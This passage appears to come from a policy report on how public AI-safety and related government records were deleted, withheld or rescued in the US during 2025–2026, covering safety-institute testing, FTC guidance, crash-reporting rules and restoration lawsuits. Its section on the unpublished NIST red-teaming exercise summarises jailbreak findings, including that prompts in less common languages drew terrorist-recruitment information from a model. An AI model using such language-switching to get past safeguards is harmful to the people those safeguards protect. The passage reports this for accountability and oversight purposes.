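| Model card on Hugging Face | The developer, on Hugging Face's servers | Public, unless the owner squashes the history | Other people's copies of the repository |
| System card in PDF form | The developer | Usually not public | Web archive captures and private downloads |
| Article behind an AI Incident Database entry | The news publisher | Rarely public | The article's text, in the database and probably its snapshots |
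| Article behind an OECD entry | The news publisher | Rarely public | An AI-written summary and labels |

No published study appears to have measured how many links in either incident collection are dead, or how many versions of system cards are missing. The closest evidence concerns other documents, such as the 95 inaccessible Hugging Face repositories and the three safety frameworks that Zhu could not retrieve. Judging by Pew Research Center's figures for ordinary web pages, hundreds of the AI Incident Database's roughly 5,000 source links could be broken by now, though established news sites may keep their articles longer than the average website. A programmer could check by downloading a snapshot of the database and testing every address, which would take perhaps a day. Counting missing system cards would be much harder, because nobody has a complete list of the versions that once existed.

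### Governments start testing

Until 2023 almost all published safety tests of leading models came from developers or academics. That July seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House, and eight more joined in September. They agreed to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, and to publish a report on each significant new model covering its safety evaluations and limitations.

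This promise was the closest thing to a duty to publish that the United States had at the time. It applied only to models more powerful than the best ones then available, and companies could leave out details of dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible. It set no minimum time for keeping a report online. It also carried no penalty for companies that broke it, although the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, could in principle treat a broken public promise as deceptive.

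President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of very large models to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the President powers over industry for national defence. The general threshold for reporting was 10²⁶ computing operations in training, probably more than any developer had used by then.

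The order did not require anyone to publish these reports. The Defense Production Act allows companies to request confidential treatment for information they submit, so a FOIA request would probably have failed. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended the obligation to keep producing the reports, but the text of the order is still easy to find because the government had printed it in the Federal Register.

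The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, while Britain was hosting an international summit on AI safety and setting up its own institute, now UK AISI. The executive order had given NIST many tasks but had not mentioned a safety institute by name. NIST already had legal authority to research measurement and standards, and in March 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute. But no statute established the institute or defined its duties. In July 2024 a Senate committee approved a bill that would have done so, but it never became law. The institute could therefore outlast the executive order, but a Commerce Secretary could rename it or change its job without asking Congress.

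The institute's access to unreleased models depended on the developers' consent. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The announcement described joint research and feedback to the companies on possible safety improvements, but did not mention any duty to publish the results.

In May 2024 the British institute published test results for five models under the code names Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Readers learned that leading models had certain weaknesses, but not which product had which weakness. Even a perfect archive of the report would therefore be of limited use as a record, because only the institute's internal files connect the colours to the models.

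On 19 November 2024 the American and British institutes published the results of their first joint test. The report identified the model as an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released four weeks earlier. The institutes tested its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and the strength of its safeguards. The American testers found that publicly known *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, worked in most cases against the built-in protections they tested. A similar report on OpenAI's o1 followed in December.

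Each institute put the Claude results on its own website, so an order from one government could not have removed both copies. The American institute published the report as a PDF and a blog post, apparently without a number in NIST's regular report series, which made it easier to lose than the institute's numbered drafts on managing misuse risk. Anthropic had released a different model called Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, and only the release date tells the two apart. An archive that filed the report under the model's name alone could therefore attach its findings to the wrong model.

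The voluntary commitments, the executive order and the announced terms of the testing agreements did not set a retention period. The Federal Records Act and NIST's records schedules governed how long the US institute's own files had to be kept, and the Public Records Act covered the British institute's files. No similar rules protected the test results that companies kept to themselves.

The US institute, which became CAISI in June 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026, still has no general legal duty to publish its evaluations. It has no founding law, so anyone who objected to the halt in publication reported in June 2026 had to rely on general laws such as the Paperwork Reduction Act.

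## The first AI records lost or withheld, 2025

Pages began to disappear from US government websites late on 31 January 2025, eleven days into Donald Trump's second term. Human Rights Watch's *US Information Erasure Hurts Everyone* (2025) lists AIDS information pages and national health surveys among the losses. It cites one of the orders behind them, which told agencies to remove any public material promoting what the administration called "gender ideology". The New York Times counted more than 8,000 missing pages within days. Agencies restored some of them, but Human Rights Watch found no comprehensive account of which pages had been removed or restored. Agencies also changed data that stayed online. Schneider's *Federal websites are going dark as evidence of mass tampering* (2025) reports that two researchers examined 232 federal health datasets modified in the first quarter of 2025 and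 found almost half "substantially altered", mostly by replacing "gender" with "sex". That order was not about AI, but the public lost some AI records in the same year, and one report had already failed to appear before Trump took office.

### The FTC's blog posts

While Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), from 2021 to January 2025, its staff used the agency's blogs to explain how they thought consumer law applied to new products. The posts were not legally binding, but they gave companies an idea of what the FTC might sue over.

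In March 2025, the FTC under its new chair, Andrew Ferguson, deleted more than 300 blog posts, most of them from Lina Khan's time as chair, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*. Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts*, which relies on reporting by Wired, describes the loss as four years' worth of business guidance. The guidance included advice about AI and material on the agency's privacy cases against Amazon and Microsoft.

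The FTC removed three more posts on AI later in the year, and Wired reported their absence in October. "Consumers Are Voicing Concerns About AI" described complaints people had sent to the FTC. "On Open-Weights Foundation Models" argued for releasing open-weight models. "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm" covered commercial surveillance, fraud, impersonation and illegal discrimination, and urged companies to protect the public before their products became "a future FTC case study". Bellan (2025), in *FTC removes Lina Khan-era posts about AI risks and open source*, dates the posts, in that order, to October 2023, 10 July 2024 and 3 January 2025. The FTC removed the first and third posts in August 2025 and the post on open weights in September.

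The FTC gave no reason. When Gizmodo asked for one, it got an automatic reply from a spokesperson who was away because of a government shutdown. The closest thing to an official motive is in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for a review of Khan-era FTC investigations that might rest on "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". That passage does not mention blog posts. The plan also encouraged companies to release open-weight models, so a wish to align the website with policy does not explain the September removal well. The FTC may have cared more about who wrote the posts than about their content.

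The FTC removed the three posts too late to keep their text from the public. They had been online for between seven months and almost two years, which gave routine crawlers plenty of time to copy them. Common Dreams could still link to a copy of the January post after the FTC's address for it began returning an error. That post went up during the 2024 End of Term crawl, so the crawl may hold another copy.

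The FTC took down plain advice but left more formal documents in place. In August 2026 its own search still listed statements by Khan and a summary of the agency's technology work from June 2021 to January 2025. A historian could reconstruct much of Khan's policy from these documents, but a small business looking for plain advice about a chatbot would probably never have read them.

An unnamed FTC source told Wired that the removals raised "serious compliance concerns" under the Federal Records Act and the Open Government Data Act. Neither claim looks strong on the public facts. Taking a page offline does not in itself breach the Federal Records Act, and nobody has shown that the FTC destroyed its copies. The Open Government Data Act covers data, and the posts were mostly prose. The Paperwork Reduction Act seems a better basis for a complaint about the March removals, because four years of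 business guidance looks like a "significant" information product and the FTC apparently gave no notice before ending public access to it. That argument is much weaker for the removal of three separate posts.

### The case for withdrawing old guidance

The FTC did not defend the removals, but a reasonable defence exists. Companies use guidance to learn what an agency thinks now, and outdated posts on a government website can mislead them. A small company that finds the January 2025 post might spend money protecting itself against a legal theory the FTC has since dropped. Another might adopt a practice because an old post suggests it is acceptable, when the new leadership intends to sue over it. A new administration also has no general duty to keep publishing its predecessor's opinions as if it shared them.

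During the Biden administration, FTC leaders put "warning" labels on older guidance they disagreed with and left the text online, Wired reported. The label shows that companies can no longer rely on the guidance, and people who need the wording for something else can still read it. A company accused over its conduct in 2024, for instance, may want to show what the FTC was telling businesses that year, and anyone who wants to know how the policy changed needs both the old and new versions.

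A search engine or chatbot can quote a paragraph of old guidance without the label warning that it is no longer in force. An agency can reduce that risk by moving old guidance to a separate archive and asking search engines not to index it. The danger of misleading firms is therefore a fairly poor reason to delete guidance, though it is a good reason to take it out of force.

It also fits some of the three AI posts better than others. A warning about future enforcement can go out of date when the enforcers change, but the post about complaints recorded what consumers had told the FTC by October 2023, and that record is still accurate under a new chair.

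### The red-teaming report that NIST did not issue

*Red teaming* means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it can go wrong. In October 2024 about 40 researchers spent two days red teaming commercial AI products at CAMLIS, a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, ran the exercise with NIST, which never published the report on it. The testers found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises an August 2025 Wired investigation.

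The public knows about its contents from people who took part. Their targets were Meta's Llama model, a platform for building AI models called Anote, Synthesia's generator of video avatars, and a security product from Robust Intelligence. Testers who wrote to Llama in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati could get information about joining terrorist groups. Other products revealed personal data or provided help with cyberattacks.

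The exercise also tested NIST AI 600-1, the agency's guide to the risks of generative AI. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), a short paper by the organisers and others, explains that the testers worked through six of the guide's risk categories and then judged how useful the categories were. The testers reportedly found some too vague to use. The unpublished report therefore contained criticism of a government standard as well as evidence about four companies' products.

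This exercise is easy to confuse with the pilot of Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a NIST testing programme. The pilot took place in the same autumn with the same non-profit, and the organisers picked testers for the conference from the 30 people who had scored highest in the pilot's online round. NIST did write up the pilot, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025).

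| | ARIA pilot | Exercise at CAMLIS |
|---|---|---|
| Date and place | September to October 2024, with online red teaming | October 2024, in Arlington |
| Red-team testers | 457 enrolled | About 40 |
| Targets | Seven applications from five organisations | Products from four companies |
| Tasks | Make systems reveal TV spoilers, give harmful meal plans or get travel advice wrong | Produce harmful results in six of NIST's risk categories |
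| NIST report | AI 700-2, November 2025 | None |

Someone searching for the lost report could mistake AI 700-2 for it. AI 700-2 has a DOI and mostly explains how the ARIA pilot worked and how NIST measured the results. NIST published it under the Trump administration, so officials were evidently not suppressing everything connected with ARIA.

The Commerce Department and NIST declined to explain the missing report. Several people familiar with the matter told Wired that the findings went unpublished to avoid a clash with the incoming administration. If so, the decision was made in President Biden's last weeks. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had been "very difficult" even under Biden. One participant suspected that the reason was resistance to topics linked to diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government had become more interested in AI's role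 in weapons of mass destruction.

A different participant wrote about it in *unofficial publication*, a post on a Williams College website. According to the post, the testers wrote a report "documenting the vulnerabilities and exploits we deployed", which was never published. The post is good first-hand evidence that the report existed, but the participant only hints at why it was not published, by mentioning that this was January 2025. The fuller accounts of the motive come from unnamed sources who spoke to one magazine.

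A more routine possible explanation, which nobody in government has offered, is that the findings were withheld to give companies time to repair the flaws. Security researchers usually allow this time before they publish, and a list of 139 attacks might have required months. But the companies had applied to take part, their staff were present, and NIST could have published a summary without the working details.

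If Wired's sources are right, NIST withheld a finished record for fear of offending the incoming administration, without any order from it. That makes the decision hard to document. A FOIA request for instructions from the new administration would find none, because it had not yet taken office when NIST made the decision. As late as October 2025, Kennedy and colleagues named NIST as their partner in the online pilot but called their partner at the conference an "undisclosed" part of the US government.

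NIST probably broke no law by not publishing the report, because no statute required it to. If NIST received a copy, it must keep it as a federal record, and anyone can request it under FOIA, though NIST could try to withhold parts as internal advice or companies' confidential information. One reason for more hope here than in most cases of withholding is that outsiders wrote at least part of the text, and some of them may still have drafts. Whether they can release those drafts depends on what they agreed to beforehand.

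The attacks have probably lost most of their practical value because the products have changed. The comments on NIST's categories may stay useful for longer. The AI Action Plan called for red teaming much like this exercise, and also for NIST to remove misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. The unpublished report is some of the best evidence of how the guidance worked in practice before any such revision.

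### Crash reports for automated vehicles

An agency can also reduce what the public will know by requiring companies to report less. Since 2021, an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required carmakers and operators to report certain crashes that happen while an automated system is in use or within 30 seconds afterward. The order covers *Level 2* systems, such as Tesla's, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays responsible, and *automated driving systems*, such as Waymo's, which do all the driving.

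NHTSA amended the order on 24 April 2025, and the changes took effect on 16 June. The table compares the deadlines in NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) with those in the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). Each crash belongs in the first row that fits it.

| Most serious result of the crash | Level 2, old rule | Level 2, new rule | Automated driving, old rule | Automated driving, new rule |
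|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital treatment | 1 day | 5 days | 1 day | 5 days |
| Vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist | 1 day | 5 days | 1 day | 5 days |
| Air bag opens | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle needs towing | 5 days | No report | 5 days | 5 days |
| Other damage above $1,000 | No report | No report | Monthly | Monthly |
| Damage of $1,000 or less | No report | No report | Monthly | Monthly, but only if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

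The main loss is in the fourth row. Manufacturers no longer have to report a Level 2 crash in which the car needs towing but nobody goes to hospital, no air bag opens and no pedestrian or cyclist is hit. Scientific American's *Self-Driving Cars Have New Rules in the U.S. Here’s Why That Matters* describes a wider change, in which Level 2 fender benders would drop out of the data, but the 2023 order already didn't require manufacturers to report most of those. The new $1,000 threshold applies only to automated driving systems.

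Some smaller changes got less attention. The old order covered crashes in which a pedestrian or cyclist influenced the driving without being hit. If a Level 2 car swerved around a cyclist and struck a pole, the manufacturer had to report it. Now the manufacturer has to report that crash only if it qualifies on other grounds. When two companies were involved in one crash, both had to file, which gave researchers two accounts to compare. Now one report is enough unless the second company knows something materially different. Companies also no longer have to confirm each month that they have nothing to report, so an outsider can't tell whether a company had no crashes to report or failed to file.

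It is uncertain how much information will be lost as a result. The Associated Press's *Tesla Could Benefit the Most From New NHTSA Rules* (2025) counted 1,040 reported crashes of partly automated vehicles in the previous twelve months, more than 800 of them involving Teslas. One analyst expected the number of Tesla reports to fall significantly. NHTSA replied that only 8% of all reported crashes were Level 2 cases that had to be reported solely because a vehicle was towed. If "all" includes crashes of driverless vehicles, these cases would make up more than 8% of Level 2 reports. The share could be higher still because the database's towing column was mostly blank.

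The total number of reports did not fall. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA expects 3,704 Level 2 reports a year and calls this consistent with what it has received under the new rule. That is more than three times the Associated Press's count, presumably largely because more people are using these systems. The figure does not show how many crashes with towed cars are missing from the total.

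NHTSA has explained itself more fully than the FTC or NIST. It said the amendment would keep the safety benefits of reporting "while reducing unnecessary burdens", and that reports of minor crashes rarely contained anything investigators could act on. It said automated driving systems needed the stricter rule because they have no human driver to step in. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy spoke of cutting red tape in a race with China. NHTSA estimated that the yearly burden fell from 31,319 hours to 19,208, a drop of roughly 110 hours per company, though part of the drop reflects better estimates and more practice at filing.

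Critics had reasons to suspect a favour to Tesla, but the evidence also fits an ordinary cut in paperwork. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was advising Trump and had complained that the old rules made the company look bad, because its cars drive far more miles with such systems than anyone else's. The tow-truck exemption helps only Level 2 manufacturers. However, NHTSA had asked for more from driverless vehicles since 2021, and it kept a programme that Trump's transition team had reportedly wanted to scrap, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025).

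The safety objection applies whatever the motive. In comments accompanying Hawkins's *Tesla won’t have to report as many Level 2 crashes* (2025), Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety argued that less severe crashes can be very important for spotting a problem early. A car towed away after hitting a barrier at low speed may have the same software fault as one that later kills somebody. NHTSA can still learn of such crashes from owners' complaints and the press, but it will learn of fewer.

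These critics attacked the amendment as bad policy but did not accuse NHTSA of breaking the law. NHTSA announced the change openly, and its programme page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, archives the earlier orders and the data from before 16 June 2025. The FTC could have done the same with its old guidance. Researchers still cannot compare the two periods properly, because they would have to remove the tow-only Level 2 crashes from the older data, and the blank column prevents them from identifying all of those.

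The public files have other gaps. A company can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports says many companies have drastically underreported crashes, and some manufacturers may not learn of a crash unless the owner tells them. When NHTSA asked for comments in 2026, some people proposed independent checks on what companies submit, including cryptographic ledgers. NHTSA declined because it said verification would delay reports and add to the burden, and such ledgers were outside the programme's scope.

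The collection could also lapse without anyone deciding to end it. The order runs for three years from April 2025, and the Paperwork Reduction Act also requires approval from the Office of Management and Budget. NHTSA last received that approval on 6 March 2023, for three years, and in May 2026 it was asking to have it reinstated. Companies are not required to respond to a collection that lacks a valid approval number. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which a future administration could still repeal, but only publicly.

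## Copies and court orders: what was recovered, 2025

On 6 February 2025, six days after the first health pages disappeared, Harvard Law School's Library Innovation Lab released a copy of the datasets listed on data.gov, the US government's data catalogue. The same day, Doctors for America, a group of physicians and medical trainees, asked a federal judge to order the health agencies to restore their pages. The copying was faster and covered far more material, but the lawsuit returned pages to the agencies' own websites, where doctors looked for them. That took until December and covered only pages the plaintiffs could name.

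### What the rescuers copied

Harvard's copy held more than 311,000 datasets, totaling 16 terabytes. The lab had gathered them over 2024 and 2025 and planned to add new ones daily. The lab's software packages each dataset with a description and a list of hashes, then signs and timestamps the package. In 2017, the DataRefuge volunteers had tried to establish the same kind of trust in their copies with paperwork. Readers of the Harvard copy still have to trust that the lab downloaded the right file.

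The main weakness of the data.gov copy is that the lab's software fetched only what the catalogue linked to directly. Data.gov mostly lists files hosted on other agencies' websites. If an entry led to an introductory page with the data a few clicks further on, the lab copied only that page. The catalogue also leaves out most ordinary web pages. CAISI's test reports are web pages and PDFs, so a complete copy of data.gov could easily contain none of them.

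The End of Term partners were better placed to catch that kind of document. Their crawl began in autumn 2024, before the inauguration, so they had recent copies of the old wording for many pages. EDGI had lacked such copies for most of the addresses on its list in 2017. In early February 2025, with about two-thirds of the work done, the Internet Archive put the collection at more than 500 terabytes and 100 million unique pages, roughly the total the National Archives had given for all the earlier crawls together. Interactive databases were as hard to crawl as before.

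The Data Rescue Project, which data librarians and archivists set up in February 2025, worked on those harder cases. Volunteers download a dataset, describe it and deposit it in a repository such as DataLumos, which the University of Michigan runs for government data. A public tracker shows who has taken which dataset, so that volunteers don't duplicate each other's work. The tracker came to list more than a thousand datasets, each of which a person had looked at. That is far fewer than Harvard's 311,000, but dataset counts are a poor basis for comparison, as the StreamCat example from 2017 showed. Volunteers can't copy confidential files that agencies release only to approved researchers, and these include some of the most useful health and education data.

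A few groups rebuilt whole tools. EJScreen was an EPA map that combined pollution and population data by neighbourhood. The EPA took it offline in early February 2025, saying it was carrying out the President's executive orders. A coalition called the Public Environmental Data Partners, which includes EDGI, was able to put a working version online within weeks because the EPA had published the underlying data and much of the code.

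### Saving a dataset and continuing it

A rebuilt EJScreen starts to go out of date as soon as it is online. The clearest example is the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) list of every US storm, flood, drought or fire that did at least $1 billion in damage, with the estimated cost of each. NOAA announced in May 2025 that it would stop updating the list, citing "evolving priorities, statutory mandates, and staffing changes". It left the old figures online, so nobody had to rescue them. They cover 403 disasters from 1980 to 2024, which cost more than $2.9 trillion.

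Adding new disasters was much harder. Each estimate draws on public insurance programmes, crop losses and private insurers' data, some of it confidential, and someone has to adjust for uninsured damage. Climate Central, a non-profit research group, managed it by hiring Adam Smith, the scientist who had run the list at NOAA. It relaunched the database in October 2025 and counted 14 disasters in the first half of the year that cost about $101 billion in total. The Los Angeles fires in January accounted for more than half of that.

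The series survived, with a gap of some months, because one expert was available and a charity was willing to pay. Users also have to accept that the new estimates are comparable with the old ones, which is easier when the same person makes both. An outside group that wanted to continue CAISI's evaluations could likewise hire the center's former testers. It would still need AI developers to hand over unreleased models, and developers have much less reason to do that for a charity than for the government.

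### The Internet Archive's own risks

Almost every rescue effort relies on the Internet Archive, a single charity with a modest budget. In October 2024, as the End of Term crawl was starting, attackers stole details of about 31 million user accounts and flooded the site with traffic. The Wayback Machine was down for several days, then returned in read-only form, and for some weeks visitors could not use it to save pages. The stored captures survived, but a page that appeared and vanished during those weeks was less likely to be saved.

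The Archive has also spent years in court over copyright. In September 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against its lending of scanned books, and it has withdrawn more than 500,000 titles from lending. Record companies sought more than $600 million in damages over its digitised 78 rpm discs before settling in September 2025. Neither case concerned government web pages, most of which have no US copyright, but a large enough judgment could have bankrupted the Archive, which also holds the web captures.

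In August 2025 Reddit began blocking the Internet Archive from most of its pages, saying that AI companies were using the Wayback Machine to take Reddit's content. Several large news publishers have restricted the Archive for similar reasons. Federal agencies mostly do not, so the main risk is to the press articles that incident reports rely on. An AI developer could also ask the Archive to exclude its website, and the archived copies of its old system cards would then disappear from public view with the rest of the site.

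The Archive became a federal depository library in July 2025, formally joining the network that receives government publications. This status doesn't protect it from hackers or copyright suits, and a second custodian with its own copy would help more.

### Doctors for America v. OPM

On 29 January 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal workforce, sent a memo giving agencies two days to take down all public material that promoted "gender ideology". Doctors for America sued in response on 4 February. One day after hearing arguments on the group's request for emergency relief, Bates (2025), in *Order*, gave the health agencies until 11:59 that night to restore the pages the group had listed.

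John Bates, a federal district judge in Washington, first had to decide whether anyone had suffered an injury that a court could consider. He found that two doctors had. Stephanie Liou used advice on sexually transmitted infections from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to deal with a recent chlamydia outbreak at the Chicago high school where she worked. Reshma Ramachandran said that looking for other sources on contraception took up part of her patient visits, which lasted about 20 minutes. Some of her patients depended on booked transport and might wait weeks for another appointment. Bates treated the lost time and poorer care as concrete injuries.

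The government replied that the doctors could still read some of the pages on the Wayback Machine. Bates was not persuaded, because the Wayback Machine does not capture every page and its copies do not appear in search engines, so a doctor would have to know that it existed and know the page's old address. These limits separate a web archive from a usable mirror. Volunteers later put up RestoredCDC.org, a browsable copy of the CDC site from before the removals, which solves part of the problem.

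The exchange also shows some tension between the two remedies, because better outside copies make it easier for the government to say that a removal harmed nobody. Stopping copying for that reason would be a mistake, since a copy is available at once and a court order may never come. Copies can also help win the case. CDC had posted a notice that it was changing its site to comply with the President's orders, and Bates quoted a Wayback Machine capture of that notice as evidence of the agency's decision.

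Bates thought the doctors were likely to win on two grounds. The first was that CDC and its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), had not given the notice that the Paperwork Reduction Act requires for "significant" information products. Bates used a dictionary to define "significant" and found that pages that guide medical practice qualify. The department's own guidelines already counted a web page as an information product. Under his reading, it seems that an agency that announces it will remove an important page must keep the page up until the removal date. The second ground was that the agencies had given no reasoned explanation and had ignored how heavily doctors relied on the pages.

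### The July judgment

The final ruling came on 2 July, after San Francisco had joined as a plaintiff and the suit had grown to cover more health agencies. Bates cancelled the OPM memo and the HHS directive that followed it (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Order*, 2025). The plaintiffs were to list the pages they relied on, and the agencies had to restore the 29 January version of any listed page they had removed or substantially changed because of the memo or the directive.

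The plaintiffs won Counts I and III, which concerned the directives. OPM had no legal authority to give other agencies such an order, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management*, and neither directive came with real reasons. HHS had issued its directive on the day of OPM's deadline, leaving its staff less than two days to comply. Judge Bates described the policy as "remove first and assess later", according to Law&Crime's *'Ill-conceived from the beginning'* (2025). He also asked why the agencies had deleted whole pages when they could have removed only the words they objected to. Removing only the words would have been worse for anyone worried about silent edits, because a missing page is easier to notice than an altered one.

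The government won Count II, which challenged the removals themselves. The Office of Personnel Management's *Defendants' Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) had argued that HHS did not issue "orders" when it maintained its own websites, and that simply making information unavailable did not violate the Paperwork Reduction Act. The first argument probably explains the split result. A written directive to all staff is a definite decision that a judge can review. Deleting a particular page is less obviously one, although Bates had been willing to treat the removals that way in February.

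This victory could matter a lot in the next case, although Law&Crime called it "a bit hollow" because cancelling the directives brought the pages back anyway. If an official removes one AI report after a phone call, the plaintiffs may have no directive to challenge. The July judgment didn't rest on the duty to give notice, so the February ruling on that duty remains preliminary. The government never accepted that ruling. In May it reported that none of the pages it had reviewed needed notice under the Act, though it offered to give notice before changing four of them.

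The agencies did not appeal in time, and the government paid $55,000 in legal costs. But Bates wrote that the court would not stop the agencies from "attempting to craft a lawful policy with similar objectives", Healthcare Dive reported.

### How many pages came back, and when

Accounts of the case give the number of pages as 212, 225 or 222, and each figure was correct at its date. The plaintiffs' first list had 212 entries, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *Defendants’ First Compliance Report* (2025), but 11 of them were only names or descriptions with no web address. When the government asked what some of these meant, the plaintiffs supplied several addresses for a single entry, which brought the list to 225, according to the agency's *Defendants’ Third Compliance Report* (2025). Three of the 225 were duplicates, so the agency's *Defendants’ Fourth Compliance Report* (2025)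 lists 222.

The agencies had to report every Friday. Their reports show quick progress over the summer and a long tail:

| Date in 2025 | In compliance | Not covered by the order | Still to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July | 67 | 6 | 139 |
| 1 August | 101 | 23 | 101 |
| 8 August | 126 | 22 | 74 |
| 29 August | 167 | 22 | 33 |
| 19 September | 185 | 26 | 11 |
| 21 November | 192 | 27 | 3 |
| 12 December | 195 | 27 | 0 |

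Most of the 67 pages in the first row had probably already been restored because of the February order. According to the Office of Personnel Management's *Defendants’ Tenth Compliance Report* (2025), the agencies had dealt with 95% of the list by 19 September. The last 11 pages, all from the CDC, took another twelve weeks. The government shutdown that began on 1 October presumably explains much of this delay, since no reports appeared between 26 September and 21 November, the date of the Office of Personnel Management's *Defendants’ Twelfth Compliance Report* (2025). In the Office of Personnel Management's *Defendants’ Seventh Compliance Report* (2025), the government attributed the slow pace before the shutdown to a lack of staff, the layers of approval needed to change a website, and the repeated tests that some databases require.

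The Office of Personnel Management's *Defendants’ Final Compliance Report* (2025) is dated 12 December, more than ten months after the removals and more than five after the judgment. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Federal Government restores access to critical public health data* (2025) counted 195 restored "websites", which matches the table, but they were mostly single pages. Some entries were home pages whose subpages the agencies also had to restore, so the number of pages is higher.

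The figure of 195 out of 195 is based on the agencies' own judgment of whether each page complied. One CDC page about using an antibiotic to prevent infections was counted as restored even though it had moved to the agency's archive site, where fewer people will find it. An outsider could check the rest by comparing the live pages with captures from before 29 January, and the End of Term crawl should have many of those captures.

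The other 27 pages fell outside the order because, according to the agencies, any change to them had nothing to do with the two directives. The Office of Personnel Management's *Defendants’ Second Compliance Report* (2025) lists one of them, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) page on identifying and measuring bias in medical AI, with the note "Not Subject to Order". This does not establish that the FDA removed the page, or why. But because the order covered only removals made for one particular reason, a page that disappeared for another reason, or for no recorded reason, could stay down.

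Many restored pages also carried a disclaimer, which the agencies had added in February, calling the information "extremely inaccurate" and "disconnected from the immutable biological reality that there are two sexes". The plaintiffs objected, but Bates found that they had not identified an injury from the disclaimers that would let them sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The disclaimers are a cruder version of the FTC's warning labels under Biden. They are tolerable for preservation, but worse for a patient who wants to know whether to trust the advice.

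### Three other lawsuits

Gordon Schiff and Celeste Royce, two doctors whose articles disappeared in the same purge, won a separate lawsuit. They had written for the Patient Safety Network, a government website about medical errors. According to the ACLU of Massachusetts, the purge removed articles containing terms such as "LGBTQ", including one about endometriosis. The judge called this "a textbook example of viewpoint discrimination", which the First Amendment forbids, and the government reposted the articles on 27 May 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Schiff v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management*. The endometriosis article is also among the 195 pages in the other case, so at least one of those pages was back online before the July judgment.

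Authors can use this argument only if they were speaking for themselves. Outside researchers who write for a government site may qualify. CAISI's own staff probably would not, because when employees write as part of their job, courts generally treat it as the government's speech.

*CREW v. OMB* was about a public database of apportionments, the documents the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) uses to release funds Congress has approved and tell each agency how much it may spend and when. In 2022, Congress required OMB to post these documents online within two business days. OMB took the database down in March 2025. Its director, Russell Vought, said the documents contained sensitive information about decisions still under discussion.

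The watchdog group CREW and the Protect Democracy Project sued. In his *Memorandum Opinion* of July 2025, Judge Emmet Sullivan found nothing unconstitutional in Congress requiring the government to tell the public how it parcels out public money, and told OMB to "stop violating the law!" An appeals court refused to suspend the order in August, and the database came back that month. Protect Democracy had been republishing the apportionments on its own site, OpenOMB, so the older ones stayed available throughout, but only the court order could make OMB publish the ones it was still writing.

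The third suit ended without a ruling on the main dispute. On 30 January 2025, a Department of Agriculture official told staff to find pages that focused on climate change and "archive or unpublish" them. The Northeast Organic Farming Association of New York and two environmental groups sued in February, saying that farmers used the pages to plan for bad weather and apply for grants. They argued that the department had violated the Paperwork Reduction Act's notice rule, failed to give reasons for the removals, and failed to post records that FOIA requires it to post. On 12 May, nine days before a hearing, the department told the court it would restore the pages. The suit very likely caused the reversal, but it set no precedent on any of the three arguments for later plaintiffs to use.

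| Case | What disappeared | Plaintiffs' best argument | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Doctors for America v. OPM* | Health pages and data | Directives issued without authority or reasons | 195 pages restored by December |
| *Schiff v. OPM* | Articles by outside doctors | Discrimination against a viewpoint | Articles reposted in May |
| *CREW v. OMB* | Spending documents | A law that required publication | Database restored in August |
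| Agriculture climate pages | Advice and maps for farmers | Untested in court | Department agreed in May to restore them |

### What an AI researcher would have to show

The doctors could sue because they relied on the pages, and they won because the directives gave no reasons for the removals and ignored that reliance. A careful agency can fix both faults by writing a memo that admits people use a page, explains why removing it matters more, and gives notice. An explicit legal duty to publish is harder to get around, since good reasons for hiding a document don't excuse an agency from posting it. Even with such a duty, OMB kept its database offline for nearly five months.

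If NIST deleted its July 2026 assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, a researcher who wanted it restored would have to make roughly the same argument as the doctors did, because no statute requires NIST to publish it.

Plaintiffs would need to show an injury, and general curiosity about AI risk would not be enough. A hospital security officer who had been using CAISI's findings to decide whether staff could run the model would be a better plaintiff than a historian of technology. The officer's case would be stronger if they could describe a decision due that month and explain why other tests were no substitute. Academics could point to a study they could no longer finish, since Bates also counted the damage to Ramachandran's research as an injury.

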